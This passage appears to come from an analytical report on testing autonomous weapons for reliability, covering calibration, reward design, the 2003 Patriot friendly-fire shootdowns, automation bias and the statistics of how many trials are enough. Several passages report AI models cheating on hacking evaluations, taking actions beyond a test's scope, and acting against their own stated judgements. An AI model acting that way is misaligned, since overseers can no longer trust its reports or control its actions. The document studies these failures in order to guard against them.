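A shift in conditions doesn't always spoil a classifier's calibration. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) worked out when calibration survives a shift that changes the images but not the right answer for any given image. Among images that receive a particular score, the classifier's average chance of being right must stay the same. Snow could therefore make the classifier wrong more often without spoiling its calibration, provided its scores fell to match rather than staying as high as before.

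In a 2021 Air Force test, an experimental targeting program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90% confidence, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data. He was speaking from memory about one experiment, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a gap that large would make most rules based on a minimum confidence score ineffective.

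Developers can look for this fault by comparing confidence scores with actual results separately for each kind of terrain, weather and viewing angle. An overall comparison can hide it, since overconfidence in snow may cancel out underconfidence in sunshine. The comparison requires labelled images from the new conditions, and those images may not exist before a war starts.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear air. Accurate scores would let a weapon hold fire in fog, but they wouldn't help it find the target.

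### Scores that reward the wrong action

Training improves the score the developers chose, which may not measure what they wanted. The usual score for a classifier, like a weapon's hit rate, counts every mistake equally. If developers consider attacking an ambulance worse than missing a troop carrier, they have to weight the score to reflect that.

The problem is worse when a system learns how to act. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that lead to high scores. Suppose engineers train a drone to hunt military trucks. They give it 10 points for hitting one and deduct 20 for hitting a civilian truck. They also deduct 1 point for each minute in the air, because early versions circled aimlessly.

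The drone then finds a truck that has a 70% chance of being military. It can attack at once, give up for 0 points, or spend eight minutes on a second look that would show whether the truck is military, and attack only if it is. Attacking at once scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 on average, while the second look scores 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1. Training therefore favours an immediate attack with a 30% chance of hitting a civilian truck, although the engineers would have wanted the second look.

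| Action | Original score | Civilian penalty raised to 50 | Flying penalty cut to 0.25 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | +1 | −8 | +1 |
| Take a second look | −1 | −1 | +5 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the penalty for flying time produces the behaviour the engineers wanted. Raising the penalty for hitting civilians is the more obvious fix, but at 50 the drone scores highest by abandoning the attack, which makes it useless against any truck it can't identify confidently. An inspector who read only the scoring rules about civilians would have missed that the flying-time penalty was the cause.

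A weapon can also learn the wrong goal even when the score used to train it is right. If every column of vehicles in the simulator belongs to the enemy, a drone that learns to follow columns scores as well as one that learns to follow the enemy, and the difference appears only when the drone encounters an aid convoy. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a surveillance drone that makes this mistake, and a weapon that learns to reduce the sound of gunfire and starts attacking building sites and fireworks.

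Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Colijn and Podar do not name a fielded weapon that failed in this way. Their conclusion that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons goes well beyond that evidence. Other AI systems do show this tendency. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. AISI was testing general models on computer tasks, so its finding is most relevant to weapons built on such models.

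A developer may notice that a scoring rule is faulty when the score keeps rising but people who watch recordings of the missions think the behaviour is getting worse. Very fast success is another warning sign, since the program may have found a way to score points without doing the task. If the scoring rule is simple, the developer can also list a few doubtful situations and work out by hand which action scores highest in each, as in the table.

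### Agentic systems that vary between runs

The models behind an agentic system like Fury write their plans and commands one piece of text at a time. For each piece, the model calculates a probability for every possible option, and the software usually picks one of the likelier ones at random. One different choice early on, such as sending the scout drone north instead of south, changes what the cameras see and so affects every later step. Developers can switch off the random choice, but a gust of wind or a late radio message can still change what the system does.

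A serious fault may appear in some runs and not in others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI security evaluation. Someone who watched one of those runs at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such actions. Scout AI's public demonstration was also a single run, so it could have missed a fault that appears only in some runs.

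Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching what it does. In AISI's October 2026 inquiry, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often carried out simulated attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found similar results in other companies' models. This matters when a commander approves a system's plan in advance, because the approval is worth little if the system then does something else.

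General models also differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions that they may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In early November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

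Other leading models guess far more. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 70% of those it did not get right. A buyer who chose the model with the most correct answers would have got one that usually guesses when it lacks the answer. The test asks about subjects such as law and health, not pictures of trucks, so the rates can't be applied to targeting, but they show that a developer has to measure how often the particular model in the weapon guesses.

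Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports an Air Force experiment in which algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, and some of the plans looked plausible but were wrong. Major General Robert Claude said people would have to check that the plans were viable "for the foreseeable future". People can reject a bad plan before a mission, but they have less time to do so when a system writes new commands during it.

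To find such faults, developers can run the same mission many times from the same starting position and compare the logs, looking especially for commands that depart from the approved plan. They can also order the system to find a red vehicle where there isn't one. The system passes if it reports finding nothing. If it picks an orange van instead, it might also accept a near match when choosing a target in war.

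### Software that changes after the tests

A weapon's software can change in two ways after it has been tested. In online learning, the system adjusts its own parameters while in use, so each mission can leave it slightly different. In retraining, developers use new data to produce a new version and then install it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, warns that both can alter a system's behaviour after deployment. It calls for monitoring, repeated tests and strict records of which version is in use.

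Nobody appears to have published a count of weapons that learn while in use. Retraining between missions is better documented. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian companies that train small models on small datasets so they can update them quickly as the battlefield changes. On present evidence, officials should worry more about recent updates than about drones that learn in flight.

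An update can make a network less accurate on some types of target even when its average accuracy improves. In another of Shaya's radar experiments, networks learned 40 types of vehicle from images taken at 15 degrees above the horizontal, then had to name them in images taken at 60 degrees. They got 22.4% right. Shaya then replaced half of the training images for 30 of the types with images taken at 60 degrees. The new networks named those 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, but accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%. They misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30.

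Across all 40 types, accuracy would have risen from about 22% to about 54%, so a developer who checked only the average would have thought the new version was much better. But if the ten neglected types included buses and ambulances, the new version would be more dangerous to civilians than the old one. Shaya calls such errors confident, but the experiment counted wrong names and did not report confidence scores. The networks also had no way to answer "unknown".

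Training a detector to find camouflaged vehicles involved a similar trade-off. When Stein and colleagues raised the share of artificial images in the training data from 25% to 50%, using one version of their image editor, the detector's score on vehicles with special coatings rose from 76.5 to 79.8, but its score on vehicles under foliage fell from 68.9 to 62.9.

A developer can catch these losses by keeping a fixed set of test images, running every new version on it and comparing the results for each type. If a weapon produces different results on the same images and nobody has recorded an update, something has changed without the developer's knowledge.

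### Narrow weapons with fixed software

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that few of them resemble Fury. Many do one narrow job, keep the same software from test to use, and attack targets that look like nothing else. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* argues for new rules on AI weapons but accepts much of this. It says the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple. Many drones in Ukraine are narrow in another way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision that stores an image of a target and stays locked on while the target moves. If a pilot picked the target, the software didn't have to classify it as a tank.

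The reply is strongest on changes after testing, because software that nobody updates and that doesn't learn in use stays the same as the version tested. The reply also largely answers the concern about variation between runs, because in practice a simple classifier is as repeatable as a set of fixed rules. Sensor data still vary from one flight to the next, but the weapon's software adds no randomness.

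It works fairly well for mistaken goals too. A munition that can only dive at a radar or keep circling has few unexpected ways to earn points, and if engineers wrote its rules by hand, there was no training score to get wrong. The rules can still be bad, but an engineer can read them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force general Luke Cropsey argues that with narrow uses, people keep a good intuition for what the results should look like and can check the AI's work. That helps testers, but an autonomous weapon fires without waiting for an operator to make that check.

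Even narrow systems can misidentify targets that aren't distinctive. The American Patriot air defence system was built for a narrow task, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq one classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired on its recommendation and killed both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry traced the accident to several causes, including how the Patriot classified targets and the fact that the Tornado was not broadcasting its identity. Without that signal, the fast-moving jet looked enough like a missile for the Patriot to confuse the two.

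Recognition can also get worse over time if the software stays fixed, because the enemy can learn what the weapon looks for and hide it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on his front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works in massive offensives, where vehicles move in the open. A developer who relies on distinctive targets needs recent evidence of how the enemy hides its vehicles, and may have to choose between keeping outdated software and updating it, which means testing it again.

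## Checking for emergent behaviour when systems and people interact

Some failures appear only when a weapon's parts, its crew and other machines work together, even if each has passed its own tests and the developer has fixed every known fault in the weapon. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the problem, even though the date line's location was well known.

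Testers can't try every combination of conditions, even for a modest system. Suppose a drone's behaviour depends on 30 conditions that are each on or off, such as whether the enemy is jamming GPS, whether the radio link works and whether there is snow on the ground. These combine in 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, ways, and a simulator that ran one combination a second would take about 34 years to test them all. A thousand computers would finish in 12 days, but ten more conditions would raise the time to about 35 years again.

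The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of machines. A swarm of 100 drones contains 4,950 pairs, and the drones in any pair might collide, jam each other's radios or each act as if the other had checked the target. The swarm also contains 161,700 groups of three. Repeated test flights of a single drone test none of these interactions.

Testers can save much of this work by choosing combinations carefully. Eight well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings among the 30 conditions, which is enough to cover failures that need only two conditions to coincide. But they can easily miss a failure that needs four or five conditions at once.

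Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, notes that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and argues that the testing practices of the time could not provide it. Testers cannot list behaviour that nobody has anticipated, but they can look for the kinds of system in which it tends to cause accidents. Sociologists have debated these kinds of system since long before AI weapons existed.

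### Perrow's theory and its rival

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such systems affect one another in ways the operators can't foresee (complexity), and a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in (tight coupling).

His standard example, which Scharre retells, is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipe closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure-release valve opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some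 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

Engineers could have prevented any one of these faults, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow accepted that better design and training make accidents rarer. When a system could still cause a catastrophe, he thought society should compare the danger with the cost of the alternatives, and sometimes abandon the system.

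Other researchers, including Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, point to organisations that run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" train people thoroughly, expect failures and study near misses as closely as accidents. A military example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme, set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat since 1915, about one every three years. Between 1963 and 2003, when an admiral gave Congress these figures, it lost one, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Submarines probably improved in other ways over that period, but the change is too large to dismiss.

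Perrow's supporters and critics disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that effort lowers the accident rate and neither promises a rate of zero. An official who knows only that an accident is inevitable over a long enough time can't tell whether to expect one next week or next century, because that depends on the rate and on how often forces use the system. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side at each encounter, a campaign with a million encounters will produce about 100 such attacks.

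Scharre agrees more with Perrow than with the critics. He accepts that SUBSAFE works, but doubts that many military units in many countries could copy it for autonomous weapons. Submariners are a small, specialised community, and even so, the Soviet and Russian submarine fleets had far more accidents than the US fleet. His doubt seems even more reasonable for cheap drones, which armies give to large numbers of soldiers with little training.

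### One fault across a whole fleet

Scharre measures a weapon's danger partly by how much damage it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. He compares weapons that might use the same software to find enemy radars. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so a software fault has little time or space in which to do harm. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, but can hit only one wrong target. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all.

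Armed forces rarely use just one drone, and every copy of the same software has the same flaws. Suppose 100 soldiers each have a 1% chance of choosing the wrong target in a certain situation, and their mistakes are independent. On average, one of them will make the mistake. Now suppose 100 drones share software that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes all of them choose the wrong target in that situation. The average is again one wrong attack, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100. If the situation arises everywhere at once, say because the enemy has started using a new decoy, all 100 attacks may happen before anyone works out why the first one happened.

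Most reliability figures give an average error rate, which can't distinguish these two cases. Scharre proposes that a person approve each attack separately. Like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, this gives people a chance to stop after the first mistake.

He argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, because people differ. That is broadly right, but soldiers with the same training who are looking at the same display differ less than he suggests. The Patriot, the American system that shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, offers some evidence of how well human approval works.

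### The British Tornado

The Patriot uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and fires interceptors at those it identifies as threats. Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on the screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

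They fired, and the interceptor hit the Tornado as the jet descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence named the two men killed as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. According to The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army review, three minutes passed between the software classifying the jet and the interceptor destroying it.

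The inquiry into this accident found a long list of contributing factors, even though much of what was involved had worked as intended or passed its checks. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted transponder, which answers identification signals, and found it in order. The Patriot software applied its criteria correctly, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew was fully trained and followed the rules of engagement.

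| Contributing factor | Kind |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of those Iraq was thought to have | Design |
| The Tornado's cockpit gave no warning of some power failures in the transponder | Design |
| Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little emphasis on spotting false alarms | Training |
| The battery lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the US, and had not loaded a second set of identification codes | Organisation |
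| The procedures for flying home took no account of where the Patriots were | Organisation |
| The transponder failed on a flight whose path led towards this battery | Chance |

The aircraft and the night were a matter of chance, but people could have changed everything else in the table beforehand. The inquiry concluded that a reply from the encrypted transponder would have prevented the attack. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

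The inquiry also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor. The phrase means that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters. A person still approved the shot, and in the Pentagon's terms the Patriot was a semi-autonomous weapon that night.

The American investigation put more emphasis on the failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to that failure and found no negligence. Someone who read only that summary might have repaired British transponders and left the Patriot's over-broad criteria unchanged.

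### The American F/A-18

On 2 April, 11 days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's findings, described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered the battery that seemed to be the target to prepare for launch. A news account in the AI Incident Database adds that the centre had also mistaken the jet's flight path for a missile's. Central Command's summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet.

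Scharre, who corresponded with the Army researcher John Hawley, gives a different version. There was no missile. The one on the screen was probably caused by electromagnetic interference, possibly because the Army had arranged its radars in an unusual way. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare, without realising or remembering that it was in automatic-fire mode, in which making it ready was the same as ordering it to fire. Investigators never established why the interceptor hit the F/A-18. According to MIT Technology Review, each interceptor carries its own radar, so this one may have locked on to a jet that happened to be nearby.

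The two versions call for different repairs. If the software mistook a jet for a missile, engineers need to improve how it classifies objects. If it tracked something that wasn't there, they need to deal with the interference and make the firing mode impossible to overlook. Scharre's version also suggests that adding a safeguard can create a new opportunity for error. The Army introduced the standby order to prevent a second accident, but the operator misunderstood the step that took the battery out of standby.

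A third case ended without deaths. About a day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. Counting the two friendly jets, 18% of the 11 engagements were mistakes. But the war involved 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, so the batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If they had two million, the error rate was one in a million. At that rate, a tester who flew a jet past a battery 1,000 times under typical conditions would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing a shootdown.

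Earlier exercises had shown the Army that the Patriot positively identified too few aircraft, according to a 2003 briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The exercises could detect this problem because they measured identification, which failed often, rather than shootdowns, which were rare. But nobody had fixed it, and a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that it remained "puzzled" by this.

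According to Scharre, the Army has since corrected the faults behind the 2003 cases. Friendly fire has continued. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses the more recent loss of three American F-15s and leaves open whether a Kuwaiti jet or a Patriot battery hit them. If each jet had an independent 1% chance of a failed transponder, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A shared cause is therefore much more likely, perhaps on the side receiving the signals.

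### Why the supervisor may not catch the error

After the 2003 accidents, the Defense Science Board's task force concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. But a person had approved the shot at the Tornado, and giving that person more authority would have changed little without better information.

A Patriot crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon for an anti-radiation missile looks the same whether the software is right or wrong, so a crew that relies on it isn't making an independent check. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one other piece of evidence, the missing reply to the identification signal, but it seemed to confirm the mistake. They had no direct link to headquarters, where someone might have known that a British jet was returning.

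Training made the problem worse. Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

The effect on safety can be large. Suppose the software mistakes 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. A supervisor who catches nine out of ten of these errors reduces the rate to 1 in 10,000. A supervisor who sees little besides the software's own answer, and catches only one error in ten, reduces it to 9 in 10,000, barely below the 10 in 10,000 expected with no supervisor. An official who assumes the second supervisor performs as well as the first will underestimate the accident rate by a factor of nine.

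More time doesn't necessarily solve this. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American weapons officer was steering a missile towards a suspected Serbian radar, using the picture from a camera in its nose. The picture became clear only 12 seconds before impact, and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The Patriot crew had about five times as long to decide, but they had no picture of their target.

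Knowledge from outside the system can also help operators catch its errors. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned from what he knew about nuclear strategy that a real first strike would not consist of only five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

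*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may become less common as people gain experience with AI. That is plausible if the experience includes seeing the system fail. The Patriot had been in service for about two decades by 2003, and its crews were still learning to trust it. Remote supervisors of drones may have even less information for judging the system. Breaking Defense notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working.

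### When opposing systems react to each other

In each Patriot case, everyone who made a mistake was on the same side and could share information afterwards. But enemies don't share their software, so neither side can test how its weapons will interact with the other's.

Suppose side A's drones respond to any hostile move with 1.5 times its strength, while side B's respond with 0.6 times. Each full round multiplies the intensity of the exchange by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after ten rounds it has fallen to about a third of its starting level. If B's drones respond at 0.8 instead, the factor is 1.2, and after ten rounds the intensity is six times its starting level. A's developers may have tested against a simulated opponent set to 0.6 and concluded that incidents die down by themselves, and examining their own software would not reveal the mistake.

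The speed of the exchange determines whether people can step in. If each of ten rounds takes an hour, leaders have ten hours to notice and call a halt, but they have only 20 seconds if each round takes two seconds.

Financial markets had such an episode on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Automated trading programs reacting to one another at least made the fall worse, though what started it remains disputed. US regulators blamed one unusually fast automated sale, while prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts for shares that fall too quickly, and more than 1,000 halts took effect on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that no outside authority can impose such a halt in a war.

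Researchers have used wargames to explore what might happen when systems and people interact. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future in which China dominates its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said they used the game to examine whether decisions at machine speed can lead to escalation at machine speed.

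The researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other, without anyone caring much. In the game, the fighting escalated until people died, and Wong said that it was "a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways that the players did not expect and could not manage. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. This is worrying because a side that gives its machines more autonomy also makes it harder for its own people to intervene.

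The game can show that such a path to war is conceivable, but not how likely it is. It contained no real autonomous weapons, so the machines' actions depended on assumptions about how such weapons would behave. Different players, or the same ones on another day, might have backed down. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends wargames with other scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China, but it was designed to compare people's decisions with those of language models.

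Burgess Laird, who also co-wrote the RAND report, describes a more specific danger in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020). A country may reduce its attacks to show restraint and leave room for talks. Weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as an opening and attack harder. Laird concedes that people misread such signals too. But a government can order its officers to hold back during negotiations, while it cannot send new instructions to a drone that has lost its radio link.

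### What testers can do

Testers can begin by mapping what each part of a system needs from the others, including the people. A map of the Patriot battery would have shown that it relied on transponder replies, codes loaded at the battery and information from headquarters to avoid hitting friendly jets. It would also have shown that two of these safeguards were less independent than they looked. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider view of the airspace, and the British inquiry thought this might also have made it harder to get the codes. But a map contains only the connections that somebody has thought of. An engineer at Three Mile Island would have had little reason to connect a leaking seal to the pumps that cooled the reactor.

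Simulation with many units can turn up combinations that nobody thought to look for. Suppose an accident like the Tornado's needs five conditions to coincide: a descent that fits the criteria for a missile, a dead transponder, missing codes, no link to headquarters and a crew inclined to fire early. That combination may be extremely rare in real operations, but a simulator can switch each condition on at random in half of its runs. All five then coincide in 1 run out of 32 on average, and 100 runs have about a 96% chance of including the combination. But a simulator can't reveal a problem that depends on something its builders left out, such as interference between radars, and its builders have to guess how the enemy's software behaves.

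Testers can also inject faults during exercises with real crews. They can switch off a jet's transponder, put a false missile on the screen or delay a message by 30 seconds, then see whether the crew holds fire. This is probably the best way to measure automation bias, because it records how often people reject a wrong answer. Crews who know a test is under way may be more suspicious than they would be in war, so the faults should come without warning and among many correct alarms. Even then, testers will find only weaknesses to the faults they chose to inject.

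Designers can cut some of the couplings between parts so that one failure doesn't lead directly to another. An American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds automatically marks out no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person separately confirms each target before it fires. Designers could also limit how many attacks a fleet of drones makes before someone reviews the results, or give the fleet two independently written versions of the target recognition software. These measures limit the damage from a hidden flaw but don't reveal it, and both versions of the software may contain the same mistake if their developers used the same training images. Some couplings are useful. The Patriot crew was more likely to make a mistake because it had no link to headquarters, so designers need to check what information each coupling carries before they remove it.

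Slowing a system down gives people time to notice a failure. It helps most when new evidence is likely to arrive during the wait, as it probably would have when the Tornado's flight path changed. It helps less when the operators' instruments are misleading, which is why the stuck valve at Three Mile Island went unnoticed for more than two hours. Delay can also be dangerous. If the symbol on the Patriot's screen had been a real missile, a crew that waited could have been killed. A drone that has found an unidentified boat in open water can usually circle safely for another ten minutes, but a ship's gun may have only seconds to stop a missile.

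## Calculating how many tests are enough

Testers who fly a jet past a missile battery, or put a false missile on a crew's screen, have to decide when they have done it often enough. The Pentagon's directive sets no number, so somebody has to choose the highest acceptable failure rate and how sure the testers must be that the weapon's rate is below it. They also have to agree on what counts as a trial and as a failure. For an autonomous weapon, a trial might be one search of an area, and a failure might be any attack on the wrong object.

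### Trials without a failure

Call the highest acceptable failure rate p. A weapon that fails at exactly this rate gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, such a weapon has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials, so 100 successes in a row are weak evidence that a weapon is any better. Testers who want 95% confidence choose n large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

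(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n must be at least about 3/p.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

"95% confidence" means that a weapon with a failure rate of p or worse would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a weapon that passes has a 95% chance of being reliable enough. If manufacturers submitted 100 designs that each failed 1 time in 100, about five would pass the 299-trial test, and all five would be too unreliable.

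Expensive missiles rarely undergo close to 299 trials. POGO, an American watchdog group, reports that a Lockheed Martin missile-defence system intercepted 12 targets out of 12 in ten flight tests between 2007 and 2015, and that the company claimed a "100% success rate". Solving (1 − p)¹² = 0.05 gives a miss rate, p, of about 22%, so the tests can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the system misses one target in five.

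If the weapon fails during the test, more trials are needed. A weapon with failure rate p has at most one failure in n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For p = 1 in 1,000, this probability falls to 5% at about 4,740 trials, compared with 2,995 when there are no failures. With two failures, the number rises to about 6,290. Testers should decide before they start how many failures they will allow, or they may be tempted to continue until the result looks good.

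An official may also want a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 kinds of condition, such as day and night in ten kinds of terrain. That takes 20 × 2,995 = 59,900 trials. Spreading a single set of 2,995 trials over all 20 would give each condition only about 150, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above 2% in that condition, but not a lower one.

Even a very reliable weapon can fail a test this strict. A weapon that fails 1 time in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, but only about a 0.3% chance of completing all 59,900 without one. An official who insists on a perfect record in every condition will reject almost every weapon, including those that are safer than the ones already in use.

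### False alarms

A weapon that searches for its own targets usually encounters far more harmless objects than targets, so a low error rate per object can still produce many wrong attacks. Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects, 10 of them targets, and the weapon detects 95% of targets and wrongly marks 1% of everything else. On average, it will mark 9.5 targets and 9.9 other objects. If it attacks everything it marks, about half of its attacks will be unintended engagements.

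The proportion depends heavily on how common targets are, even though the weapon is the same in every row of this table:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Targets marked | Other objects marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |

A test range with equal numbers of tanks and trucks would therefore greatly overstate the accuracy of a weapon meant for a countryside full of trucks. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the weapon found all 10 targets in the third row, about half of its marks would still be wrong. To get the share of wrong marks below 10% there, the developer has to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Testers can confirm that rate by showing the weapon 2,995 different harmless objects and seeing it mark none of them.

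### When the formula holds

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, conditions occur as often in testing as they will in use, and the weapon stays the same.

Repeating similar tests makes the trials less independent. Suppose testers show the software ten photographs of each of 299 vehicles, and it gives the same answer to all ten photographs of a vehicle. The 2,990 photographs then amount to only 299 trials, and the testers can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 100, whereas 2,990 independent trials would be almost enough to claim 1 in 1,000. Similarly, if each of the missile-defence tests with two targets in one flight counts as a single trial, the record is ten successes in ten trials, which rules out only failure rates above 26%, rather than above 22%.

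Failures also tend to come in clusters. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. An error can corrupt the data a program has stored, making the next failure more likely. In agentic systems, each step affects the next. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that correlated errors can make testers' margins of error too small.

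Assessors can include doubts about whether the tests are independent in the calculation, as Salako (2022) proposes in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Salako and Zhao found that a perfect record sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is presumably because a long run of successes also fits a system whose failures come in long streaks, and the tests may have ended before a streak of failures began.

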